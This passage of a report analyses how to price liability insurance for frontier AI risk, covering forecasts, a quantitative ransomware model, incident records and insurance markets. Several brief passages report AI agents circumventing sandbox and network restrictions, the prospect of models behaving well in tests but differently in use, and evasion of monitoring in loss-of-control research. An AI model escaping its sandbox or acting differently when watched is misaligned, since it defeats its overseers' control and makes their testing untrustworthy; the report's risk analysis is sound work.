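Forecasts usually cover several years, so pricing a yearly policy requires a conversion. If the chance of at least one accident in n years is q, and every year is equally dangerous, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n). For the LEAP experts' 62 percent between mid-2026 and the end of 2050, q is 0.62 and n is 24.5, which gives 3.9 percent a year. The table does the same for other forecasts:

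| Forecast | Probability over the whole period | Probability per year | Pure premium, if every event costs the insurer $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die by 2030, slow progress (LEAP experts) | 0.08% | 0.02% | $1.8 million |
| More than 10% of people die by 2030, rapid progress (LEAP experts) | 1% | 0.2% | $22 million |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050 (LEAP public) | 35% | 1.7% | $170 million |
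| 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050 (LEAP experts) | 62% | 3.9% | $390 million |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050 (LEAP superforecasters) | 70% | 4.8% | $480 million |
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 (Delphi experts) | 21.5% | 4.7% | $470 million |

The highest premium is about 270 times the lowest. Much of that gap exists because the forecasts describe different events, but members of the public and superforecasters answered the same question, and their answers still differ by a factor of almost three.

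The assumption that every year is equally dangerous may also be wrong. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff 2023) distinguishes risks that recur every year from those that come with a single event, such as the creation of a particular kind of system. If most of the danger comes with one new system, a level premium charges too much before that system exists and too little afterwards. The LEAP experts' answers about timing imply a fairly steady risk of 3 to 5 percent a year, so the assumption is at least consistent with their forecasts.

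It is much harder to defend the assumption that every event costs one developer's insurer $10 billion. Here is what happens to the LEAP experts' $390 million when invented but reasonable assumptions replace it:

| Assumption added | Pure premium per year |
|---|---|
| Every event costs the full $10 billion | $390 million |
| The typical event costs $500 million | $19 million |
| Courts hold a developer liable for half of these events | $10 million |
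| Five developers share the risk equally | $2 million each |

These changes reduce the premium by a factor of 200 without changing the forecast. Nobody asked the panel how much the typical event would cost or who would be liable for it, and those answers affect the premium more than whether the probability is 35 or 70 percent.

A real insurer would add a margin for uncertainty about the risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects that without a cap on liability, premiums would be prohibitive because the risk is so large and uncertain. He also argues that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. If he is right, an insurer could not rely on developers' risk estimates to correct the surveys.

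### Whether policy should use these forecasts

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of AI extinction risk. They say forecasters have neither a record of similar past events, like the one motor insurers have, nor physical laws like those astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. The estimates therefore rest only on the forecasters' judgement, which nobody can test on extremely rare events.

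By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without an AI catastrophe to rule out a 1 percent yearly chance of one, even if the risk stayed constant. Superforecasters have shown skill, but on questions whose answers became known soon afterwards.

Forecasts about AI's abilities, which people can check sooner, haven't been stable either. In 2022 the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a year later the median had moved to 2047. Forecasts that shift by 13 years in one year are a weak basis for setting a premium. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's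 own uncertainty, so averaging more experts' forecasts deals with only part of the problem.

Small differences in wording can also decide whether a forecast turns out right. In the 2026 round, LEAP's experts gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. An insurer and a policyholder could litigate a similar distinction for years.

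Defenders of forecasting reply that a government which ignores these numbers must still assume a probability. If it requires $10 billion of cover and thinks $20 million a year is a fair price, it assumes at most one full loss every 500 years. Similarly, the government's $24,000 fee for the Dresden reactor would have broken even at one full loss in about 21,000 reactor-years.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. It supports identifying the assumptions behind a proposed premium and asking whether anyone has good reason to believe them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against setting a premium from a single survey's median. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That may be close enough for deciding which dangers deserve attention first, but for an insurer it could be the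 difference between a premium of $10 million and one of $100 million.

Their objection is also weaker for smaller losses than for extinction, because forecasts of smaller losses can be checked against records. Anyone will be able to compare LEAP's forecast of 2026 cybercrime losses with the FBI's figures, and a forecaster who does well on many such questions will deserve more trust when forecasting a $1 billion accident.

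The reactor experts polled for WASH-740 also used judgement in place of data, but for their most serious grade they all estimated the chance of one defined accident in one reactor over one year. An insurer covering ten similar reactors could multiply their answer by ten. AI forecasters have no such agreed unit. They could count accidents per model, per developer or per million users, but both LEAP and the Delphi study asked about AI as a whole. A LEAP expert's 62 percent may combine a failed power grid, a cyberattack on a bank and a malfunctioning weapon, so an insurer covering one developer cannot tell how much of it to charge for.

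## Attempts to model frontier AI risk quantitatively

Researchers have begun to break AI risks into steps and estimate each one, as Rasmussen's team did for core melts. One group has estimated yearly losses in dollars from cyberattacks that AI might make easier. Its models are much less useful for the rare, enormous accidents that matter most for a liability cap.

### Reactor methods applied to AI

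In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues set out a version of PRA for AI systems. Nobody could examine every hazard, so the assessor samples them systematically by considering the AI's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access. The assessor then traces forward from a hazard to possible harm and backward from the harm to its possible causes, as in event trees and fault trees.

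Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

The assessor picks broad bands that span orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities. This is sensible when little is known, but multiplying the bands together produces an even wider one. Suppose an AI certainly has some dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it within a year is between 1 and 10 percent, and the chance that the misuse causes harm is also between 1 and 10 percent. The yearly chance of harm is then between 0.01 and 1 percent, so any premium based on it would be uncertain by a factor of 100. A regulator could still use the bands to decide which danger to deal with first.

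Other estimates start from an assumption about AI, much as WASH-740 started from an assumed release of radioactive material. Righetti and Halstead, cited by Murray and colleagues, assume that AI has enabled an extra 10 percent of science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and estimate how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone attacker. WASH-740 estimated damage rather than a change in probability, but neither estimates how likely its starting assumption is.

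*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that existing work on AI catastrophes usually uses a story or a comparison of several scenarios to convey uncertainty, and seldom models probabilities explicitly.

### A ransomware model, step by step

SaferAI, an AI risk management research group, has come closest to estimating the risk in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments. It gives every input for one of them, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, in which criminals use malicious software to encrypt the company's files and demand money to unlock them.

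The attackers are a gang of about ten people with about $1 million, who use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operation. They choose companies with 75 to 250 employees and get in through known flaws that the companies haven't fixed in their internet-facing software. They copy the files before encrypting them, so that they can also threaten to publish them.

The expected yearly loss is the number of gangs, times the attacks each gang attempts in a year, times the chance that an attack works, times the damage when it does. The team first estimated all four for attacks made without AI.

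They began with the number of criminal groups that use rented ransomware. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had about 190 such groups. The team assumed 150 for each of the three largest operations and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in total. They took roughly a third of these, rounded to 200, to be ten-person gangs. They then assumed that 40 percent of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29 percent of what remains get in through software flaws:

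200 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.29 ≈ 9, which they rounded to 10

The 29 percent comes from a survey of victims. The share that both steal and encrypt is much less reliable, since the sources disagreed and the team used the figure that was easiest to apply. The team thought the number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40.

Nobody records how many attacks fail, so the team estimated the number of attempts in three ways. Ten people could probably manage three attacks a week, or about 150 a year. Reports of successful attacks suggested 350 attempts a year. A gang that needs a ransom every month to keep its members motivated would have to make 400. The team settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The two higher estimates assume that 10 percent of attempts succeed, but the team later calculated a rate of 6.4 percent, which would raise them to about 550 and 625.

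The team estimated the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps and estimating how likely the attackers were to complete each one, given that they had completed the step before. The AI columns show the most likely values from a later part of the study.

| Step | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With an AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through a software flaw | 60% | 66% | 77% |
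| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Map the network | 85% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collect valuable files | 90% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Copy the files out | 85% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Encrypt the files and block recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |

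Multiplying the percentages in the second column gives 6.4 percent. Nearly all of these percentages are judgements. The report the team consulted on software flaws, for example, doesn't give the success rate of attempts to exploit them. The team put the chance of successfully running malicious code at 50 percent after weighing how many companies have antivirus software against how easily skilled attackers avoid it. An outside expert reviewed the figures.

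The damage estimates have more data behind them. A survey of companies put the cost of recovering from an attack at $638,000 for firms with 100 to 250 employees, which the team rounded to $650,000. The survey's average ransom payment for companies with similar revenue was only $106,000. The team treated that figure as a median and scaled it up to an average of $550,000, using the gap between the mean and the median in an earlier survey. They assumed that 30 percent of victims pay, which adds $165,000 to the estimate.

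Putting the four parts together:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team checked this against recorded ransom payments. Their model implies that these 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the business earned as much each, ransoms would total $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims paid in 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss. The rest is the cost of recovery, and the team had no comparable total to check it against.

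### Adding the effect of AI

The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to estimate what AI would change. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI to find, exploit or fix. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked how each input would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine accepted. Each expert made 50 estimates for the ransomware model alone, then revised them after a discussion. One gave an estimate three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. The work took so long that the team used experts for only this model and relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, for the other eight. They told it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst.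 They also ran it on the ransomware model to compare its estimates with the experts'.

A computer then drew a value for each input from the estimated ranges, multiplied the values together, and repeated this 100,000 times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. These are the yearly losses from the ransomware model, using the language model's estimates:

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
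|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every test task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The earlier $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a skewed simulated distribution. These two methods can give different results from the same inputs, so the small difference between the figures does not show that AI adds almost nothing.

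The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, compared with 25 times for WASH-1400's error bands, which Lewis's group thought too narrow. Murray and colleagues are more candid, but their range may still be too narrow. The language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. If three such inputs are each 70 percent too low, their product is about 1/37 of the correct value. The human experts expected much larger increases in total losses, in some cases by a factor of more than ten.

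For two of the nine attacks, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulation found that the AI of 2025 reduced the expected loss. The language model suggested that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. The shape of its estimates also contributed. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, and Murray and colleagues think this lowered some of the results. Suppose the original estimate is that there are most likely 10 gangs, at least 1 and at most 40, which gives a mean of 13.5. If the estimate with AI is also most likely 10, but with a range of 5 to 15, the mean is 10. The expected loss falls by about a quarter, even though the estimated danger from a typical gang hasn't changed.

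They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see which estimates they disagree with, which is impossible when a report just calls a risk "significant". A successor, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), applies the same method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and adjusts the cyber model using public incident data and tests on simulated computer networks.

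### Yearly totals and single accidents

The $102 million is a worldwide total for about 128 successful attacks a year, each costing about $0.8 million. No single attack would approach a cap of billions of dollars. A cap would matter only if the law treated many attacks as one accident, perhaps because the criminals had all used the same AI system.

The risk to an insurer depends heavily on how closely the attacks are linked. The model has 2,000 attempts a year, each with a 6.4 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, nearly every year will have between 95 and 160 successful attacks, costing about $76 million to $128 million. In an extreme invented case, every attempt relies on the same AI-discovered flaw, so all of them succeed in 6.4 percent of years and none succeed in other years. The average loss is still $102 million a year, but about one year in sixteen costs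 $1.6 billion. An insurer willing to risk $500 million could cover the independent attacks but not the linked ones.

The simulated range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion doesn't settle this, because it describes uncertainty about the yearly average, not how much one year might differ from another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given loss, which is what WASH-1400's curves showed. They also think asking experts for averages is a poor way to capture rare, very expensive attacks.

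To cover one developer, an insurer would also need to estimate the share of the harm for which a court would hold that developer liable, and the chance that the developer's safeguards stop criminals from using the AI at all. Murray and colleagues assume that the safeguards always fail, since determined people can still get around them. That may be realistic, but it gives an insurer no way to charge a careful developer less than a careless one.

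Adding up the nine models' estimates wouldn't give the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime. The team kept each scenario narrow to make it more accurate, so covering most of the field would take many more scenarios. Rasmussen's team, by contrast, tried to include every important path to a core melt.

### Whether AI meets the conditions for PRA

PRA suits nuclear plants partly because they change so little, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent. A survey of experts that takes months could be out of date by the time it ends. Murray and colleagues therefore tie their estimates to benchmark scores instead of to a particular model, so that anyone can look up the estimated risk when a better model appears. This works until a model solves every task, after which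 the benchmark can't measure further improvement.

Reactor analysts could start from fuel melting and trace what might cause it, but general-purpose AI has no equivalent event to start from. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear one, but argue that researchers now have much better catalogues of AI risks, which make it easier to borrow nuclear safety methods. A catalogue helps analysts decide which accidents to model, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

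SaferAI's method works especially poorly for crimes that nobody commits yet. Amateur hackers do not sabotage uranium plants, so the number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. Modellers would have to guess the number of attempts with AI directly. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack require a different modelling approach.

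Failure rates are also hard to estimate. Engineers have records of thousands of pumps and valves, but criminals don't publish their failed attacks and many victims don't disclose attacks. The benchmarks are imperfect substitutes for what criminals do. Neither tests ransom negotiation, so the team tied that step to Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles indicate how well an attacker could encrypt files.

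*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of research, defends expert judgement by noting that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses it. The comparison is partly fair, but reactor engineers had long experience with the parts they judged, and nobody has that kind of experience with criminals' use of AI that doesn't exist yet. Experiments comparing attackers with and without AI could replace some of the guesses, but they are expensive, and researchers can't run a realistic one on government spies.

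Copies of an AI can fail together, like pumps that share a cause of failure. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, the check may add very little protection, because both copies had the same training and may overlook the same dangerous actions. SaferAI's method accounts for links between the steps of one attack, because the experts estimate each step assuming the previous one worked. It doesn't model links between attacks, where a shared flaw would do the most damage.

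Rasmussen's team could treat the weather as stable, but cybercrime changes quickly. The average payment to LockBit's affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the operation. Defenders will presumably use AI too, but Murray and colleagues left this out of the nine models because they expect attackers to adopt it faster. They accept that the models will need continual updating.

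Deliberate misuse is easier to model for common crimes than for rare ones. Thousands of criminals acting for money produce fairly regular totals, even though each chooses a target deliberately, and insurers have long covered burglary on that basis. The risk that a lone attacker will start an epidemic is much harder to estimate this way. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on their frequency. By the rule of three, though, a few years without an attack give only a weak limit.

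Accidents in which an AI escapes human control are the hardest to fit into PRA. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to the lack of relevant historical data. An AI might also behave well in tests and differently in use, whereas a pump runs the same way in both. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to measure this danger before it causes harm. It divides loss of control into a harmful motive, the capability to act on it, and evasion of monitoring, and breaks these into 13 aspects that researchers can test. The results could show which AI system looks more dangerous and what to fix. To price insurance, insurers would still have to work out how many accidents a year a given result implies, with no past accidents of this kind for comparison.

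### Developers' thresholds and safety cases

Developers' safety frameworks mostly consist of rules that commit the company to adding certain safeguards if a model passes a test for some dangerous capability. Murray and colleagues point out that these rules set limits on a model's capabilities rather than on the risk it creates. An underwriter can learn from them what a company intends to do, but not how often accidents would still happen or what they would cost.

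US aviation regulators use a different kind of limit. A failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to move AI toward this kind of limit. It compares the limits that companies have proposed and argues that companies should use expected harm as the common measure for misuse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives some examples of risk estimates, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers lack specific guidance on presenting them without hiding the uncertainty.

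Some developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Researchers have proposed assigning a probability to each claim and combining the probabilities. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90 percent. To be 99.99 percent sure of the conclusion, a developer would have to be 99.999 percent sure of each claim. Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong result if several claims rely on the same flawed test.

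Murray and colleagues admit that their method partly shares this problem. They believe they can still reach confident conclusions because they ask experts for ranges and carry those ranges through the simulation. This accounts for the uncertainty the experts report, but if all nine underestimate how quickly criminals will adopt AI, the simulation will too, even with 100,000 draws from their answers.

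## AI incident records and what insurers will cover

An insurer that doubts a risk model's estimates would rather use past claims. By late 2026, frontier AI had led to many lawsuits and incidents, but very few payments with published amounts. Insurers were excluding AI from some ordinary business policies, and the cover they sold specifically for AI was small compared with what a developer might owe.

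### What the records leave out

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. They are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong. But news stories rarely give the victim's loss in dollars, and journalists often can't establish whether the model, the company using it or the user was at fault.

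The databases also lack a measure of exposure, meaning how much AI use the incidents came from. For example, reported incidents might rise from 200 to 400 from one year to the next, while the number of tasks AI systems carry out rises from one billion to four billion. The rate of incidents per task would have halved, but an insurer with only the database would see the count double and raise its prices when it should cut them.

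*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal incident database to supply the missing figures on how often losses happen and how large they are. The database would follow the model of aviation's safety reporting system, to which pilots report mistakes and near misses. Such reports would help show how often incidents happen and why, but figures for dollar losses would still have to come from court awards and insurers' own files.

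Companies may have reasons not to report safety problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use a safety problem reported inside a company to deny its executives liability cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. That might make executives take such reports seriously or lead their staff to write fewer of them.

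Lawsuits leave a better record, because a plaintiff has to name a defendant and describe a loss. CSIS cites figures from Testudo, which sells AI insurance, showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That is a nearly elevenfold increase, but it started from a very small number because ChatGPT did not exist until late 2022. Insurers also can't tell from the number of lawsuits how much courts will award.

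The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for it. The settlement arose from how Anthropic obtained material for its models, not from anything a model did, so it would help an insurer estimate the cost of another copyright case but would be little help in estimating the cost of a cyberattack.

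Claims over deaths are closer to accident data. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI, and other plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged suicides and murders. If courts award damages in enough of these cases, insurers will learn what a typical one costs. Web portals and social media companies largely avoided such claims because a 1996 law, Section 230, protects them from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks the law may protect AI companies less, since their systems contribute to the content.

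Insurers that specialise in AI told the Journal that the biggest developers' potential liabilities run into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. They may be right, but high estimates help them sell cover, and these figures are for potential liabilities rather than paid claims.

### Break-ins by AI agents

In 2026, developers' AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, got into outside computer systems without authorization. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that Anthropic says in the filing for its stock market listing that its models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", meaning they got out of the closed environments in which the company ran them.

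Neither the Journal nor Bloomberg Law mentions a liability claim by any organisation whose systems an agent entered. Sellers notes that Anthropic has received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, but such a demand doesn't establish how much money anyone lost. Claims could still follow because victims often have years to sue, and some may settle privately.

Until they do, an insurer can treat the break-ins as near misses, which are useful evidence about frequency. If a developer's agents broke into outside systems ten times in a million tasks, the rate is one in 100,000. But only the developer knows the number of tasks, and a rate from its own tests may not apply to its customers' use.

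Records of break-ins by AI agents are poor evidence about severity. To estimate expected claims from break-ins, an insurer must multiply their rate by the chance that one leads to a large claim and by the size of that claim. If ten break-ins have caused no large claim, the insurer can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 26 percent of break-ins lead to one. Even a thousand harmless break-ins would not show whether the first harmful one will cost $10 million or $10 billion, because the same mistake may lead an agent into an unimportant website or cause it to shut down a hospital's network.

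Nuclear regulators can learn more from near misses than AI insurers can because regulators have event trees, which map what could follow a malfunction. Since 1979 the NRC has put real malfunctions into a model of the plant and calculated how likely each was to lead to core damage. Without a comparable model of what an escaped agent might do next, an AI insurer can count escapes but can't estimate how likely each was to lead to serious harm.

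### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Insurers wrote most ordinary business policies without AI in mind, so the policies neither include nor exclude it. The industry calls this "silent" cover. The broker Aon says that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers carry is silent. Trout's December 2025 paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, reports that brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the small AI losses seen so far. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous, so insurers may owe money for a risk they never priced.

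Some insurers were writing AI exclusions by May 2025. Verisk, which supplies standard policy forms to much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April.

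Bloomberg Law reports a much bigger number, 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies filed across 49 states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state. Insurers file separately in each state, so the total probably reflects a few dozen companies filing the same exclusions in many states, which fits CSIS's count.

In late 2026, insurers had done much more to secure the option of excluding AI than to use it. AIG and Chubb can both use Verisk's exclusions, but AIG says it adopts all of the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout to date as limited and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data breaches or professional services, which can also apply to AI claims. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to leave any company that excluded AI. CSIS expects, perhaps correctly,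 that exclusions will become normal at the next round of renewals.

The wording of an exclusion can matter as much as whether one exists. Some exclusions apply to claims "for" a particular kind of AI harm, while others apply to any claim "arising out of" AI output. Suppose a factory manager asks a chatbot to draft a maintenance schedule, the schedule leaves out a boiler, and the boiler explodes. An "arising out of" exclusion might let the insurer refuse to pay for an otherwise ordinary boiler explosion.

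The new exclusions change little for the largest accidents. Trout considers it nearly certain that existing policies already exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. Yet the LEAP experts thought errors in critical infrastructure were among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster. Policies also limit the payout for any one mistake. If the limit is $5 million per claim and a client faces fifty lawsuits over one data breach, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

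CSIS traces the insurers' reluctance to a nine-part test of whether a risk is insurable. It cites the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI fails three parts outright. Insurers don't know how often losses will happen or how large the largest could be, and they know far less than their customers about which systems the customers run and how. An insurer can limit its exposure to an unknown largest loss by setting a policy limit, as the nuclear pools did, but the other two problems are harder to solve by contract.

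### How much cover a developer can buy

A few insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million and has covered a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup profiled by Fortune (2025), sells insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard that customers must meet. According to CSIS, such specialists offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

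These insurers often use testing in place of claims history. They run a model through simulated cases, count the errors and set a price. This works well for frequent mistakes. If a mortgage tool gets 20 of 10,000 test applications wrong, its error rate is about 0.2 percent, and a lender knows what a bad mortgage costs. But if 10,000 tests produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a system that handles a million cases a day could make 300 mistakes daily. The test cases also may not include the situation that leads to a disaster.

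Bloomberg Law found that some of the new policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That could rule out most frontier models, since Anthropic says that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

OpenAI has reportedly bought more cover than the maximum that specialist insurers usually offer. Insurance Journal (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. Later accounts tend to repeat the $300 million figure without mentioning that it was disputed.

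Companies can instead self-insure, which means paying claims from their own money. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering doing this with some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, and that Anthropic was using its own resources to help pay the copyright settlement.

Anthropic could now pay a very large claim itself. Its filing, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The copyright settlement is about 1 percent of that total. In 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was about $2 billion a year, Trout treated it as one of the smaller companies that might be unable to pay a $20 billion judgment.

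That money is not set aside for claims, though. Anthropic has also committed to buy around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. An accident serious enough to produce a $20 billion claim would probably drive away customers and investors as well. Self-insurance also gives outsiders no information about the risk, because nobody has to price it.

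Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, warns that even the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity or expertise" for a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also says it may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly because investors may sue over one they left out, so the warning is weak evidence about the insurance market. Sellers reports that Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are contractual promises to cover another party's losses with no maximum.

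George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, says the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Large-scale cover does exist for most industries. Trout estimates that some companies combine policies to reach totals in the low tens of billions of dollars, with a ceiling of $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion of capital above what they expect to owe. They could afford to offer more AI cover, but for now they don't want to risk their capital on it.

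| Cover | Amount |
|---|---|
| Specialist AI policies, per customer | $25 million to $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported AI cover | Up to $300 million, disputed |
| Primary insurance for one nuclear site today | $500 million |
| First reactor policies of 1957, in 2024 dollars | About $670 million |
| The most that any company can insure commercially, in Trout's estimate | $20 billion |

In 1957, insurers had no record of commercial reactor accidents, yet they offered more than twice as much coverage, after inflation, as OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy. A lack of loss data therefore cannot fully explain OpenAI's lower coverage. The nuclear insurers had spread the risk over more than 200 companies and knew the most they could lose on any accident.

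### What the quoted premiums mean

Trout gives one of the few indications of what a frontier developer would pay for a large policy. He reports, based on conversations with insurers, that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, and that cover is unavailable much beyond $500 million. These are informal estimates, not prices anyone has paid. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could gain business if developers had to buy it. He discloses this and says the company did not fund the paper.

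At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. An American nuclear operator with a single-reactor site pays about 0.22 percent of its limit a year, which would be $660,000 on $300 million. AI insurance would cost 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover. If premiums consisted only of expected claims, and every claim used up the whole policy, insurers would be expecting a full loss every 10 to 17 years from each AI developer and about every 450 years from each reactor site.

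Today's reactors have decades of operating history, so the premiums for the first reactors are a fairer comparison with AI. In February 1957 insurers quoted the Dresden plant $250,000 a year for $60 million of private cover, a rate of about 0.42 percent. The AI quotes are 14 to 24 times that rate. Nuclear insurers then had about as little experience to draw on as AI insurers do now, so something besides the lack of a record must be raising the AI price.

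Part of the difference is presumably risk, since developers already face expensive lawsuits. Another part is ambiguity, the extra charge for not trusting one's own estimate. The rest may come from the cost of tying up capital and from a lack of competition. The price alone doesn't show how large each part is. Here are two invented insurers that both charge $24 million, or 8 percent, for a $300 million policy:

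| Part of the premium | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $18 million (a 6% yearly chance of a full loss) | $3 million (a 1% chance) |
| Cost of keeping $300 million ready | Nothing | $15 million |
| Expenses and profit | $6 million | $6 million |

The first insurer thinks a full loss is six times as likely as the second does. A buyer who saw only the price could not tell which insurer had made which estimate. If the second insurer distrusted its 1 percent estimate and set its price as though the chance were 3 percent, the premium would rise by $6 million with no new information about AI.

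The capital cost is a plausible reason for much of the gap. In the earlier calculation for 1998, keeping $200 million ready for one nuclear accident cost only about $145,000 a year per policy, because 69 policies shared one fund. Only a few frontier developers could share the cost of an AI fund. They may also have claims at the same time if criminals find one technique that works on all their models, and then a single fund would not be enough.

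An AI developer that only one or two insurers are willing to cover has little power to bargain. American reactor operators have only one seller of liability insurance, but it has historically refunded much of the premium it didn't need for claims. More insurers entering the AI market might greatly lower the prices quoted to developers, even if AI became no safer.

### Cyber, terrorism and pandemics

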